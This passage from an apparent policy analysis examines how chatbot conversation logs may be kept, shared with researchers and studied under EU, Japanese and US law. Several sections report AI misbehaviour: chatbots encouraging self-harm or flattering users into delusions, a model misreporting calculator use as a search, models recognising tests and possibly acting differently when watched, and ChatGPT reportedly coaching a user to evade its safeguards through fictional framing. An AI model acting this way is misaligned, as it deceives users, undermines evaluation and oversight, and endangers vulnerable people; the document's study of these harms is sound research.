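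A separate research sample fits the GDPR's storage rule best, because the provider can give the sample its own purpose, safeguards and deletion date while the original chats follow the ordinary schedule. The provider must decide what happens to the research copy when a user deletes the original chat. OpenAI's promise to delete chats within 30 days doesn't cover those it has already de-identified and separated from the account, and Google also keeps reviewed chats after users delete them. Cutting the link to the account protects a user from curious staff, but then the provider can't find her message when she asks for its removal. The provider could keep the link under separate control for a few months before destroying it, and tell users about that period.

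Both companies now offer businesses a version of encryption that locks out the provider. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes software that looks for patterns across a customer's interactions while the content stays on the customer's own systems. OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of any risk the software finds. The consultancy Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* adds that the system saves an encrypted record of selected exchanges in the customer's storage for 30 days, and that the customer may not delete it sooner. The customer holds these records instead of OpenAI, but a court could still demand them. Slow attackers also keep their advantage because of the 30-day limit.

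Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, designed with more than 100 businesses, that sends warnings directly to the customer. This works well if a criminal has stolen a bank's password, since the bank wants to know and has staff who may lawfully read the records, but badly if the customer is misusing the model. Anthropic still runs classifiers on each request as it arrives and can act against a customer, but those checks are weakest against the harmless-looking questions that made longer storage seem necessary.

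In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer at OpenAI, argues that providers can protect both safety and privacy by combining encryption with confidential computing, in which a sealed part of a computer processes data that its operator can't see, and remote attestation, which lets outsiders check what software is running there. This argument is convincing for detecting known threats. Research is harder to do this way, because researchers often don't know what they are looking for until they have read some conversations.

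These systems were also built for organisations with security teams. The woman has no one to receive a warning about her account, and a warning that she may be suicidal could do harm if the wrong person saw it. Meta's encrypted Incognito Chat, which is for consumers, goes further than encrypted monitoring. Bonifield's *Mark Zuckerberg announces ‘completely private’ encrypted Meta AI chat* quotes Zuckerberg as saying that it leaves no log on any server. If the woman had written her message there, no court could order Meta to produce it and no buyer could acquire it, but Meta's safety team would also have no record if the chatbot had told her that she could safely stop taking lithium.

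## Access for outside researchers

When a provider keeps conversations, usually only its own staff can study them. The company then decides which failures to look for and which results to publish. For example, nobody outside OpenAI can check its estimate of suicidal planning among users against the chats.

Independent researchers who want to study chatbot harm have to find the conversations themselves. According to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), the Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 cases in which long chatbot conversations led people into delusions. The largest study of logs from people with such delusions covers 19 users. Providers probably hold the logs for most of the other cases, but the law makes it harder for them to share conversations with outsiders than to study them in-house.

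### Sharing logs with a university under the GDPR

When a provider gives the woman's conversation to a university, a second organisation holds her words. The provider has to justify the disclosure, and the university may have to justify its own use. Their duties depend on who designs the study:

- If the provider chooses the question and the method, and the university only follows instructions, the university is a processor.
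- If the university makes those choices alone, it is a separate controller. It needs its own legal ground and, for health data, its own Article 9 exception.
- If they write the research plan together, they are normally joint controllers. They have to agree who does what, and the woman can exercise her rights against either of them.

The published crisis study, which the safety team would run with a university psychologist, probably falls into the last group. The EDPB wants the partners to assess and document these roles so users know whom to contact.

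As in an in-house study, researchers should use anonymous or pseudonymised data unless identifying details are strictly necessary. Depending on the risk, they may also need confidentiality agreements, limits on reuse, checks on what they publish, or a secure processing environment, which is a controlled computer system where they can analyse data but normally can't take copies away. Such a system would suit the woman's message, which is hard to anonymise, though it wouldn't stop a researcher who reads the message from recognising her.

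The GDPR also restricts access from universities outside Europe. If a researcher in California logs in to a server in Dublin, this counts as a transfer abroad, even though the files never move. The EU has a simplified arrangement for certified American companies, but most American universities can't join it because the Federal Trade Commission has no authority over most non-profit organisations. These universities usually have to sign standard contract terms approved by the European Commission, and the provider has to assess whether American law would undermine those terms.

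### What researchers can demand under the Digital Services Act

The GDPR allows a provider to share data but doesn't require it to. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, can require the largest services to share data with researchers. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a page by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes under Article 40. Researchers who meet certain criteria can ask a company directly for publicly accessible data. Researchers vetted by a regulator can also request internal data to study "systemic risks" in the EU. The second route opened on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025).

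On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply and names no other chatbot. Google Search, which the Commission designated in 2023, includes AI-written answers. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether these answers reduce traffic to news sites.

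It isn't clear whether the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets researchers get ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that ChatGPT's designation under the act rests on its 159.1 million search users in the EU, who are only part of its user base. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can also answer without searching the web. The Commission's designation of Snapchat covered the social network but not private messaging, so OpenAI could argue by analogy that private chats are outside the act. But the act also requires companies to assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may be one.

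Their argument is persuasive for a crisis study. The act lists harm to users' mental well-being as a systemic risk, and a person who asks about stopping lithium may not know whether ChatGPT searched the web before it answered. But no regulator or court has ruled on it.

The procedure for vetted access is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) and in the act itself:

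1. The researcher applies to the regulator in her own country or in the provider's. For OpenAI, the Irish regulator makes the final decision.
2. She shows that she belongs to a research organisation and is independent of commercial interests. She discloses her funding, promises to publish the results free of charge, and explains why she needs the data and how she will protect them.
3. Within 80 working days, the regulator either sends the provider a "reasoned request" or tells the researcher why it can't. The request specifies how the provider must give access, which may be through a secure environment.
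4. The provider has 15 days to ask for changes. It may do so only because it doesn't have the data, or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets.
5. The regulator decides within another 15 days. If the provider still disagrees, it can ask for mediation, which the regulator may decline.

Commercial considerations can justify stricter conditions but not an automatic refusal. A determined provider can still cause delay. The steps before and during mediation can add 65 working days, so a contested application could take:

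80 + 65 = 145 working days, plus 30 calendar days ≈ 33 weeks

The regulator can take longer in justified cases. By the time a researcher got access, OpenAI would have erased many of the chats that users deleted after she applied.

The delegated regulation also removes the provider's biggest problem with health data. According to its explanatory notes, a reasoned request creates a legal obligation to provide the data, which is a ground for processing under the GDPR, and satisfies the Article 9 exception for substantial public interest. OpenAI could therefore have to give a vetted psychologist in Lyon a conversation that its own safety team had no Article 9 exception to study. The psychologist would still need her own exception in EU or national law. The woman whose conversation it was couldn't stop the handover by objecting, because the right to object doesn't apply to legal obligations, but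 she could object to the psychologist's use of the data.

Researchers may learn more from other records than from raw chats. The European Commission lists product test results and the change histories of moderation systems as examples of data researchers can request. If OpenAI had tested a new model on distressed users, a researcher could ask for the results without seeing any conversations, but she would have to know that the test existed. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* calls this problem the "data standoff", in which researchers must specify data they have never seen. Companies have to publish data catalogues, which helps, but the catalogues don't have to be complete.

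### Japan's academic and statistical exceptions

In Osaka, the provider generally needs the woman's consent to share her conversation with a third party. The APPI makes an exception when the recipient is a university or similar institution that needs the data for academic research, unless disclosure would unjustly harm her rights and interests. The university may also acquire her diagnosis without her consent. A provider could therefore share the conversation with a university psychologist without fully anonymising it.

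The exception doesn't cover pseudonymously processed information, so the provider would have to share the text as ordinary personal data. The provider could still remove the user's name and account details as a precaution, but Japanese law would treat the result as her personal data, and she would keep her rights over it.

A safety organisation that isn't mainly an academic body can't use this exception. It may benefit from the 2026 amendment, which adds an exception for "statistical creation" in Article 30-2. Under this exception, a company may share personal data without consent if the recipient uses them only to create statistics or for similar work, including some AI development. Three conditions protect the people in the data:

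- The company and the recipient publish their names and the kind of statistics they intend to create.
- They agree in writing that the recipient will use the data only for that purpose.
- The recipient may not use the data for anything else or pass them on.

A study of how often a chatbot fails to suggest help would probably qualify, since its result is a percentage, but a case study of one user's worsening delusions would not, because it describes a person. Many safety studies report a failure rate and quote a few conversations to illustrate it, so the researchers would have to leave out the quotations or get consent for them.

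It is less certain whether people may read the conversations to produce the count. The exception limits what the recipient uses the data for, and checking the software's labels by hand is a normal part of producing reliable statistics. The PPC could restrict such reading in its detailed rules. Until the amendment takes effect, by July 2028, an organisation outside academia needs consent or properly anonymised data.

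### No general right of access in the United States

No American law gives researchers a general right to see a provider's chat logs. A provider that wants to cooperate must still keep its privacy promises, and it may need users' consent under the Stored Communications Act. In Washington State, a company that shares health data for a purpose beyond the requested service needs separate consent to share it, unless an exemption applies.

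Litigants are in a stronger position than outside researchers to get chat logs. The publishers suing OpenAI obtained a court order for 20 million conversations, but a psychologist studying suicide prevention would have no comparable procedure. She would have to rely on volunteers, public data or an invitation from the company.

### Five ways to study conversations

The table compares the main routes open to outsiders.

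| Route | Consent | Main bias | Cost to researchers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets gathered with consent | Before using a free chatbot | Users know that others may read their chats | Low for later users | Nobody can recall published text |
| Data donation | From each donor | People choose whether to take part, and sometimes which chats to give | Recruitment, payment and secure storage | Whole histories, including details about other people |
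| Leaked or publicly shared chats | Usually none for research | People share unusual or useful chats | Low | Users may not have expected strangers to read them |
| Research inside the provider's systems | Often only the provider's general terms | The provider chooses its partners | Low, but the provider has to cooperate | Large-scale analysis of people who don't know about it |
| Aggregates released by the provider | Usually none for the particular study | The provider chooses what to publish | Almost none | Small groups may expose someone |

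### Public datasets and shared links

WildChat, which Wenting Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the best-known public dataset of chat logs. The team's website offered free access to OpenAI's models to users who first agreed to have their conversations collected and published. The original release contained about one million conversations, and software rated roughly a tenth of the users' messages as toxic. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the collection has since grown to about 4.7 million conversations from 2.6 million users.

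About 95% of those users had only one conversation, and just 837 had at least 100 conversations over 90 days or more. WildChat is therefore useful for testing how models answer many kinds of request, but much less useful for studying how someone changes over months. Its users also knew that strangers might read their messages. The woman might have asked WildChat's chatbot about the side effects of lithium, but she probably would not have told it that everyone would manage without her.

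LMSYS-Chat-1M, released in 2023, contains a million conversations with 25 models. Its makers collected them on a website where people tried out and compared chatbots, under terms of use that allowed publication. The dataset is valuable for research on misuse because it includes many attempts to get around models' safeguards. However, people behave differently when testing a chatbot than when confiding in one. Accepting a website's terms would also be weak consent for publishing someone's health data in Europe.

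Users who share chats by link have not consented to their use in research. In 2025, *The Washington Post* analysed 47,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations that users had shared this way and the Internet Archive had preserved. About a tenth involved emotional discussions, and ChatGPT began its answers with words such as "yes" almost ten times as often as with "no". The newspaper also found more than 550 email addresses in the conversations.

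The results tell us something about the chatbot's tendency to agree, but not how common any topic is, because people rarely share their dullest or most shameful conversations. A public link is also weak evidence that someone wanted strangers to study her. If the woman had created one to show her doctor the chat, she would not have "manifestly made public" her diagnosis in the GDPR's sense, and Claire would not have published anything.

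### Donated histories

Data donation, in which users export their own conversations and give them to researchers, offers better consent. Karnam and her colleagues recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each had at least 100 ChatGPT conversations and gave explicit consent after reading about the risks. The team relied on the GDPR's right of access, which lets people get a copy of their data. Almost half of the participants lived in the United States, but OpenAI's export tool works there too.

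Participants received $2 for a survey and $5 for their conversations, with up to $5 more for other files. The team didn't collect the file with names and contact details. It keeps the conversations on secure servers, doesn't share them, and will delete them within three years of the project's end. These restrictions protect the participants but prevent other researchers from checking the results against the original text.

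The donations contained 138,000 conversations and 825,000 exchanges, from December 2022 to January 2026. Health was the most common topic, at 10.1%. The share of conversations in which people followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%, increasing markedly after the release of GPT-4o. Researchers could not have observed this change in the same people from a collection of single chats.

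Researchers can also get chat logs through a broker. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 2,626 Americans whom the data company Measure Protocol had recruited and paid. The researchers received more than 1.1 million prompts without direct identifiers, and studied how the vocabulary of the chatbots' answers related to repeated prompting by users. A broker makes recruitment easier, but participants have to trust another company with their chats.

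Researchers can supervise the process more closely in smaller studies. For *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 10,536 messages from 36 students, who received up to $20 each. The team anonymised the chat histories before any researcher read them, and examined how students notice and correct the chatbot's mistakes. The results can't represent users in general, but people read part of the material line by line.

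Letting donors select individual chats introduces another bias. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, started with 553 transcripts donated by users of Replika and Character.AI and was left with 145 after very short chats and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity were removed. Exporting a complete history avoids selection by the donor, but it also hands over everything the donor wrote about people like Claire, who haven't consented.

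Donation is also an expensive way to find rare events. Suppose that donors resembled other users and a team wanted 100 people with signs of suicidal planning in a single week. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15%, it would need:

100 ÷ 0.0015 ≈ 66,700 donors

Paying each person $7 for the survey and the conversations would cost about $467,000. The provider could find the same number of people by running a classifier on logs it already has.

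### The logs of people who suffered delusions

Researchers can instead recruit people who already know that something went wrong. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some responded to a survey that a university ethics board had approved. Others gave their logs through the Human Line Project, which removed identifiers, with their consent, before the researchers saw the text. Family members also contributed logs, and one of the users had died by suicide.

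The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many to read closely, so an AI model labelled them using 28 categories. It detected delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages and labelled 21.2% of the chatbot's messages as misrepresenting the chatbot as sentient. Conversations lasted more than twice as long on average after messages expressing romantic interest. The model agreed with the researchers' majority judgement in 77.9% of a test sample, so these percentages are approximate.

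Two researchers checked every result for the most serious messages by hand and confirmed 69 messages with thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled it in 9.9%. These failures are alarming, but the study can't show how common they are among all users because it includes only people who had been harmed and were willing to share their logs.

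*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) turned the logs of 18 users into a test for newer models. It replayed 589 excerpts and had each model write the next reply. In one comparison, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the model also received 350 earlier messages, an increase that a test made only of short chats would have missed.

Long chat histories are the hardest to protect. One team used redaction software, and eight researchers then checked the excerpts for details the software had missed. The team limited the main test to excerpts of up to 20 messages because they could not reliably de-identify longer ones, and they kept the longer histories private. Their paper is inconsistent about whether the reviewed excerpts will be shared, mentioning both a release under a data-use agreement and a decision to release no data. Before donors consent,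 they should be told clearly whether excerpts from their chats will be released.

### Research by invitation, and published totals

A provider can let outsiders work inside its systems. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a joint study of ChatGPT and emotional well-being. Software analysed more than three million conversations for emotional cues, and the team surveyed over 4,000 users. In a separate experiment, almost 1,000 people agreed to use ChatGPT for 28 days. Very heavy users showed more signs of dependence, and a small group of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

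No donation study could match that scale. The volunteers in the experiment gave informed consent, but the other users were not asked individually before software analysed their conversations. OpenAI also helped design and write the study. Outside groups had more say in choosing the questions for Anthropic's 2026 studies with Clio, but Anthropic decided who could take part.

Outside researchers have even less control when a company publishes only totals. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a paper by OpenAI researchers and academic co-authors, classified about 1.1 million conversations from users who had not opted out of training. Most messages involved practical guidance, information or writing, and only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. Readers can't find out how many of those messages came from people in crisis, or what the chatbot told them. Researchers with an urgent question,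 such as whether a new model gives dangerous advice about medication, have to wait until the company decides to publish the answer.

### Proposals for wider access

Moore, Anthis and their co-authors want companies to share anonymised records of harmful conversations with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. They also want companies to publish their safety experiments whatever the outcome, and to include borderline cases in the shared records because these could reveal early warning signs. Including borderline cases would help correct the bias in their own sample, but it would also extend the collection to many people who were never harmed, and their later work shows how hard it is to anonymise a long chat history. Such logs would be safer in a secure environment than in a repository that sends out copies.

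In the United States, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a Senate bill first introduced in 2021, would have let researchers approved by the National Science Foundation obtain data from large social-media platforms. It did not pass in that Congress or the next. The bill focused on content that users share with one another, so Congress would have to extend any revived version to cover private chats with an AI.

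Providers object that access threatens privacy, security and trade secrets. OpenAI raised such objections with the Canadian investigators and in the publishers' lawsuit. The privacy objection is serious, especially for people who have opted out of every optional use of their chats, but it is a stronger argument against giving researchers copies of chats than against supervised access. A company that lets hundreds of contractors read conversations to improve its product can't easily claim that a few vetted researchers would be too great a risk. Trade secrets are a weak reason to withhold failure rates, which needn't reveal how a model works.

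Researchers who can't get access sometimes collect what they can from a company's website, at some legal risk. Character.AI has no developer interface for researchers, so *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) studied the public descriptions of its chatbots and couldn't report what users said to them. The paper justified collecting the descriptions partly by citing a US Justice Department memo on good-faith security research. The department's policy tells federal prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over such research, but it doesn't stop a company from suing or closing an account. A study of romantic role-play is also only loosely "security" research.

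*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks AI companies to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. This would protect a researcher who enters a user's message into a chatbot to see how it answers, but it wouldn't give the researcher access to the answer the user received.

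## Duties to monitor, and whether they justify reading conversations

Outside researchers usually have to ask a company for its logs, but several laws pressure the company itself to look for harm. A provider could cite those laws to justify its crisis study, so it matters whether any of them requires someone to read the woman's conversation.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models are capable enough to pose a "systemic risk". They must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply (Latham & Watkins, *EU AI Act*, 2025).

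The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits companies to "post-market monitoring", which means gathering information about a model after its release. It lists eleven example methods, such as feedback from users, rewards for reporting flaws, and joint studies with academics. Only one directly concerns records of conversations, and it specifies "privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis". The chapter also suggests monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs, which software can do as messages arrive. A provider could therefore follow the code without any employee opening the woman's conversation.

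Signing the code is voluntary, so it can't create a legal obligation that would be a ground for using personal data under the GDPR. Article 55 of the AI Act is binding, but it lets companies choose their methods, and a company would struggle to show that it had to read chats when the code offers so many alternatives. According to a recital, the act provides a legal ground for using personal data only where it specifically says so, which it does for some work on detecting bias but not for post-market monitoring.

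Article 55 still helps a provider that relies on legitimate interest, because EU law treats finding these risks as important. The article also supports reading particular conversations after something has gone wrong. If a user dies after months of talking to a chatbot, the company can hardly report on the model's role without reading what the model wrote.

### California's two laws

Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, comes closer to requiring access to conversations. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. A general chatbot with memory might qualify, but the bill excludes chatbots used only for customer service.

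Under California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a company may offer a companion chatbot only if it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. To do this, a company needs software that examines messages as they arrive, but the law doesn't require anyone to read or keep them.

From July 2027, companies must report each year how many referrals they made and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports may not contain personal information. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would also have required companies to report how often suicidal thoughts came up and to undergo regular outside audits. The legislature dropped both requirements.

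The law requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", a phrase it doesn't define. This requirement could support a crisis study, because a company would probably have to compare its detector's labels with clinicians' judgements of some conversations to show that the detector meets the standard. The company could get those conversations from volunteers.

California's other law, Senate Bill 53, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest of them to publish a safety framework. It concerns catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so it doesn't cover one person's crisis. It also doesn't require developers to search users' chats.

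Neither statute gives a provider a legal ground for studying the woman's message in Lyon, because neither is EU or French law.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before taking her own life, according to the German broadcaster DW.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. The company's vice president of global policy described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). Software had detected the account, and staff reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning", so they did not contact the police.

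The chats described violent scenarios, according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), which relays a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* cites the same newspaper for the detail that about a dozen employees reviewed the chats and some wanted to alert the police. Edelson is a law firm that has sued OpenAI over another death, but CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered a referral.

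After the police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

O'Leary's letter says OpenAI had already made its criteria more flexible, so staff can refer a case even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a means and a time. Mental-health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, the company would now report the account it banned in June 2025. It also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its software uses.

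OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, but British Columbia's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient". In September 2026, the province sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The magazine *Mother Jones* then reported that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on getting around its own safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the magazine didn't describe its sources. The federal government said the magazine's report raised "serious questions" about OpenAI, according to Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026).

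The Tumbler Ridge case is a weak argument for letting researchers read more conversations, because the failures were in abuse monitoring. OpenAI's software found the account, but the staff who reviewed it misjudged the danger, and the company missed the second account. Research could still help in future cases, for example by comparing chats that preceded real attacks with the far more numerous violent fantasies that no attack followed. If *Mother Jones* is right, the chatbot's own answers were also a safety failure, which reviewers concentrating on the user could easily overlook.

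### A duty to warn the police

A court in California may now have to decide whether an AI company has a duty to warn. In the state's best-known precedent, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who realises, or should realise, that a patient poses a serious threat to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A chatbot provider has no comparable professional relationship with its users, so the case is only an analogy.

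The wording of any such duty would affect everyone's privacy. A company liable only for threats it knew about would have a reason not to look for them, while a company also liable for threats it should have known about would have a reason to scan every conversation and report anything doubtful.

The EU already imposes a limited duty of this kind. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly tell the authorities. Article 8 forbids imposing a general duty to look for such information. It is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service. If it does, the provider has a legal ground for reporting a threat it has found, but not for searching conversations for threats. The woman's remark wouldn't trigger the duty, since suicide isn't a crime in France.

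| Law | Does it require access to conversation text? | Does it give a GDPR ground for a study? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Not expressly, though a serious incident may make it necessary to read the chats involved | Probably not |
| EU code of practice | No | No, because it is voluntary |
| California SB 243 | Yes, by software as messages arrive | No |
| California SB 53 | No | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 18 | No, it applies once the provider knows of a threat | No, only for reporting the threat |

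None of these laws obliges a provider to run the crisis study, so the provider has to justify the study on its merits.

### How many users may be in crisis

OpenAI's main estimates, published in October 2025, were that 0.15% of weekly users had explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With about 800 million weekly users, that meant roughly 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The groups overlap, so adding the figures would count some people more than once.

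To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem and to good and bad answers. Outside experts reviewed its definitions, and the company then measured real ChatGPT traffic against them. OpenAI warns that the figures may change materially as its methods improve, because the behaviour is so rare that small differences in measurement have a large effect. The announcement gives no error rates for the detection software. Clinicians who rated the chatbot's answers as desirable or undesirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

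The estimates are therefore rough, and they count people who show signs of a problem rather than people with a diagnosis. But even if the true numbers were a tenth as large, over 100,000 people a week would show signs of suicidal planning while using a chatbot whose answers might help or harm them.

### The argument for studying chats without consent

A safety team that wants to study such conversations without consent needs four claims to be true:

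1. Some harms appear only in real use.
2. Researchers can find those harms only in the text of conversations.
3. Aggregates and volunteers don't suffice.
4. The gain outweighs the intrusion.

If one of them is false, the team should choose a less intrusive method or drop the study.

### Harms that appear only in real use

The evidence for the first claim is good. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures emerge only when a model handles the full range of real requests, however thoroughly its developer has tested it. One example is the "calculator hacking" that Williams and colleagues studied, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator and presented this to users as a search. Few people would think to test for that. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), replaying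 real conversations with the new model would have exposed the behavior before release.

Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In one test in the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit found such awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse with a real user. These figures don't prove that it does, and cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

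Models are much less likely to recognise tests built from real conversations. In OpenAI's study, GPT-5.2 mistook real traffic for a test 5.4% of the time and judged replayed conversations to be tests 5.1% of the time. It recognised traditional tests almost every time. That comparison understates how realistic invented tests can be, because OpenAI's examples of traditional tests are coding benchmarks made mostly of artificial tasks. A carefully written conversation about lithium might be much harder to recognise as a test.

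Studying real chatbot use can also change it. Jonathon Penney found that fewer people read Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. If chatbot users similarly stopped mentioning their illnesses, researchers would lose the conversations they wanted to study.

Keeping the research secret won't resolve users' fear of having their conversations read, since they feel more betrayed when they learn of the research from a leak, as they did with Project Lily. A provider can reduce the fear by promising that research will never lead back to an account, and keeping that promise. It can also count health conversations before and after it announces a study, to check whether the study discourages people from discussing their health. A sharp fall would mean that the study itself is doing harm.

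### What only the text can show

Complaints, low ratings and lawsuits can reveal some harms without anyone reading the conversations. But people in crisis may not complain, and a user whom the chatbot has flattered into a delusion may rate it highly. The annual reports under California's SB 243 will show how often a chatbot referred someone to a crisis service, but finding the cases where it should have done so and didn't requires the text of the conversations.

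This supports having software process conversations much more than having people read them. Staff need to read some conversations to check whether the software is right, but they can use volunteers' chats for part of that work.

Text can also mislead whoever reads it. OpenAI's reviewers had the attacker's chats in front of them and underestimated the danger. More often, reviewers would make the opposite mistake, because violent talk is common and attacks are rare. Suppose that 800 of a chatbot's 800 million weekly users are planning serious violence. Software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

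800 × 0.9 = 720 people correctly flagged

799,999,200 × 0.001 ≈ 800,000 people wrongly flagged

Fewer than one in 1,000 of the flagged users is dangerous. Staff then read all the flagged conversations. They recognise 90% of the real cases and wrongly refer 1% of the others to the police:

720 × 0.9 = 648 correct referrals

800,000 × 0.01 = 8,000 wrong referrals

648 ÷ (648 + 8,000) ≈ 7.5%

Every week, the police would hear about 8,000 people who were planning nothing, and 152 of the 800 dangerous users would still be missed. The company would also have read the private conversations of 800,000 people. These rates are invented, but any realistic rates would lead to the same problem. More flexible criteria, like those OpenAI adopted, would catch more of the 800 but also produce more wrong referrals.

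Safety research can tolerate such errors better than policing can. A team that knows its detector's error rates can adjust the percentages it reports, and its mistakes don't send police to a user's home. But each false alarm may still lead a researcher to open a conversation that has nothing to do with the study.

### Whether volunteers are enough

Rare failures are hard to detect in aggregate data, and failures that develop slowly are hard to detect when logs are kept only briefly. Volunteers may also differ from other users. These limits don't mean researchers need everyone's logs, and the best evidence against that conclusion comes from OpenAI.

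Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether WildChat, the public collection whose users had agreed to publication, could predict how often models misbehave in real ChatGPT traffic. They had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, and used one of them, GPT-5 Thinking, to grade all the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. The predicted rates were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of eleven. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking also appeared in the new replies, at a rate similar to that in real traffic.

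With an error of that size, researchers can still distinguish a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but they cannot tell whether an update has halved the number of dangerous answers. WildChat's errors were about 37 times larger than for other kinds of failure on six kinds connected with AI agents, such as a model's false claims to have finished a task. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations also contained no more than two messages from the user, so they provide little evidence about harm that builds up over weeks.

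A provider can fill some of these gaps without using ordinary users' logs. To study coding agents, OpenAI replayed 120,000 sessions recorded by its own employees, though employees may find it hard to refuse. To study people in crisis, a provider could recruit volunteers with long chat histories and ask for their consent in advance.

Sheahan and Carroll could measure WildChat's accuracy only because they had private data to compare it with. A provider therefore has a reasonable case for occasionally checking volunteers' results against a small sample of ordinary traffic, which is a much smaller request than continuous access to all of it.

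If a provider asks for more, users have reason to suspect that safety is a pretext, because real conversations are also valuable for improving products. One way to test a provider's motives is to ask whether it would still want the conversations if it could not train on them and had to delete them after the study. A provider that accepts both conditions, and lets an outside body verify that it meets them, has largely answered the objection. Companies can also use privacy as a pretext to avoid scrutiny, as when they refuse to show independent researchers how often their chatbots fail.

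### Gain, intrusion and the police

The potential gain is large, since a million or more people a week may need good answers about suicide and self-harm, and OpenAI estimates that a single update reduced unsatisfactory answers by 65%. But such a gain counts in favour of a study without consent only to the extent that researchers couldn't have achieved it with volunteers, invented tests and users' reports. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the gain that is.

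OpenAI's results from replaying conversations don't support including the woman's chats either, because the method worked without chats from people who, like her, had switched training off.

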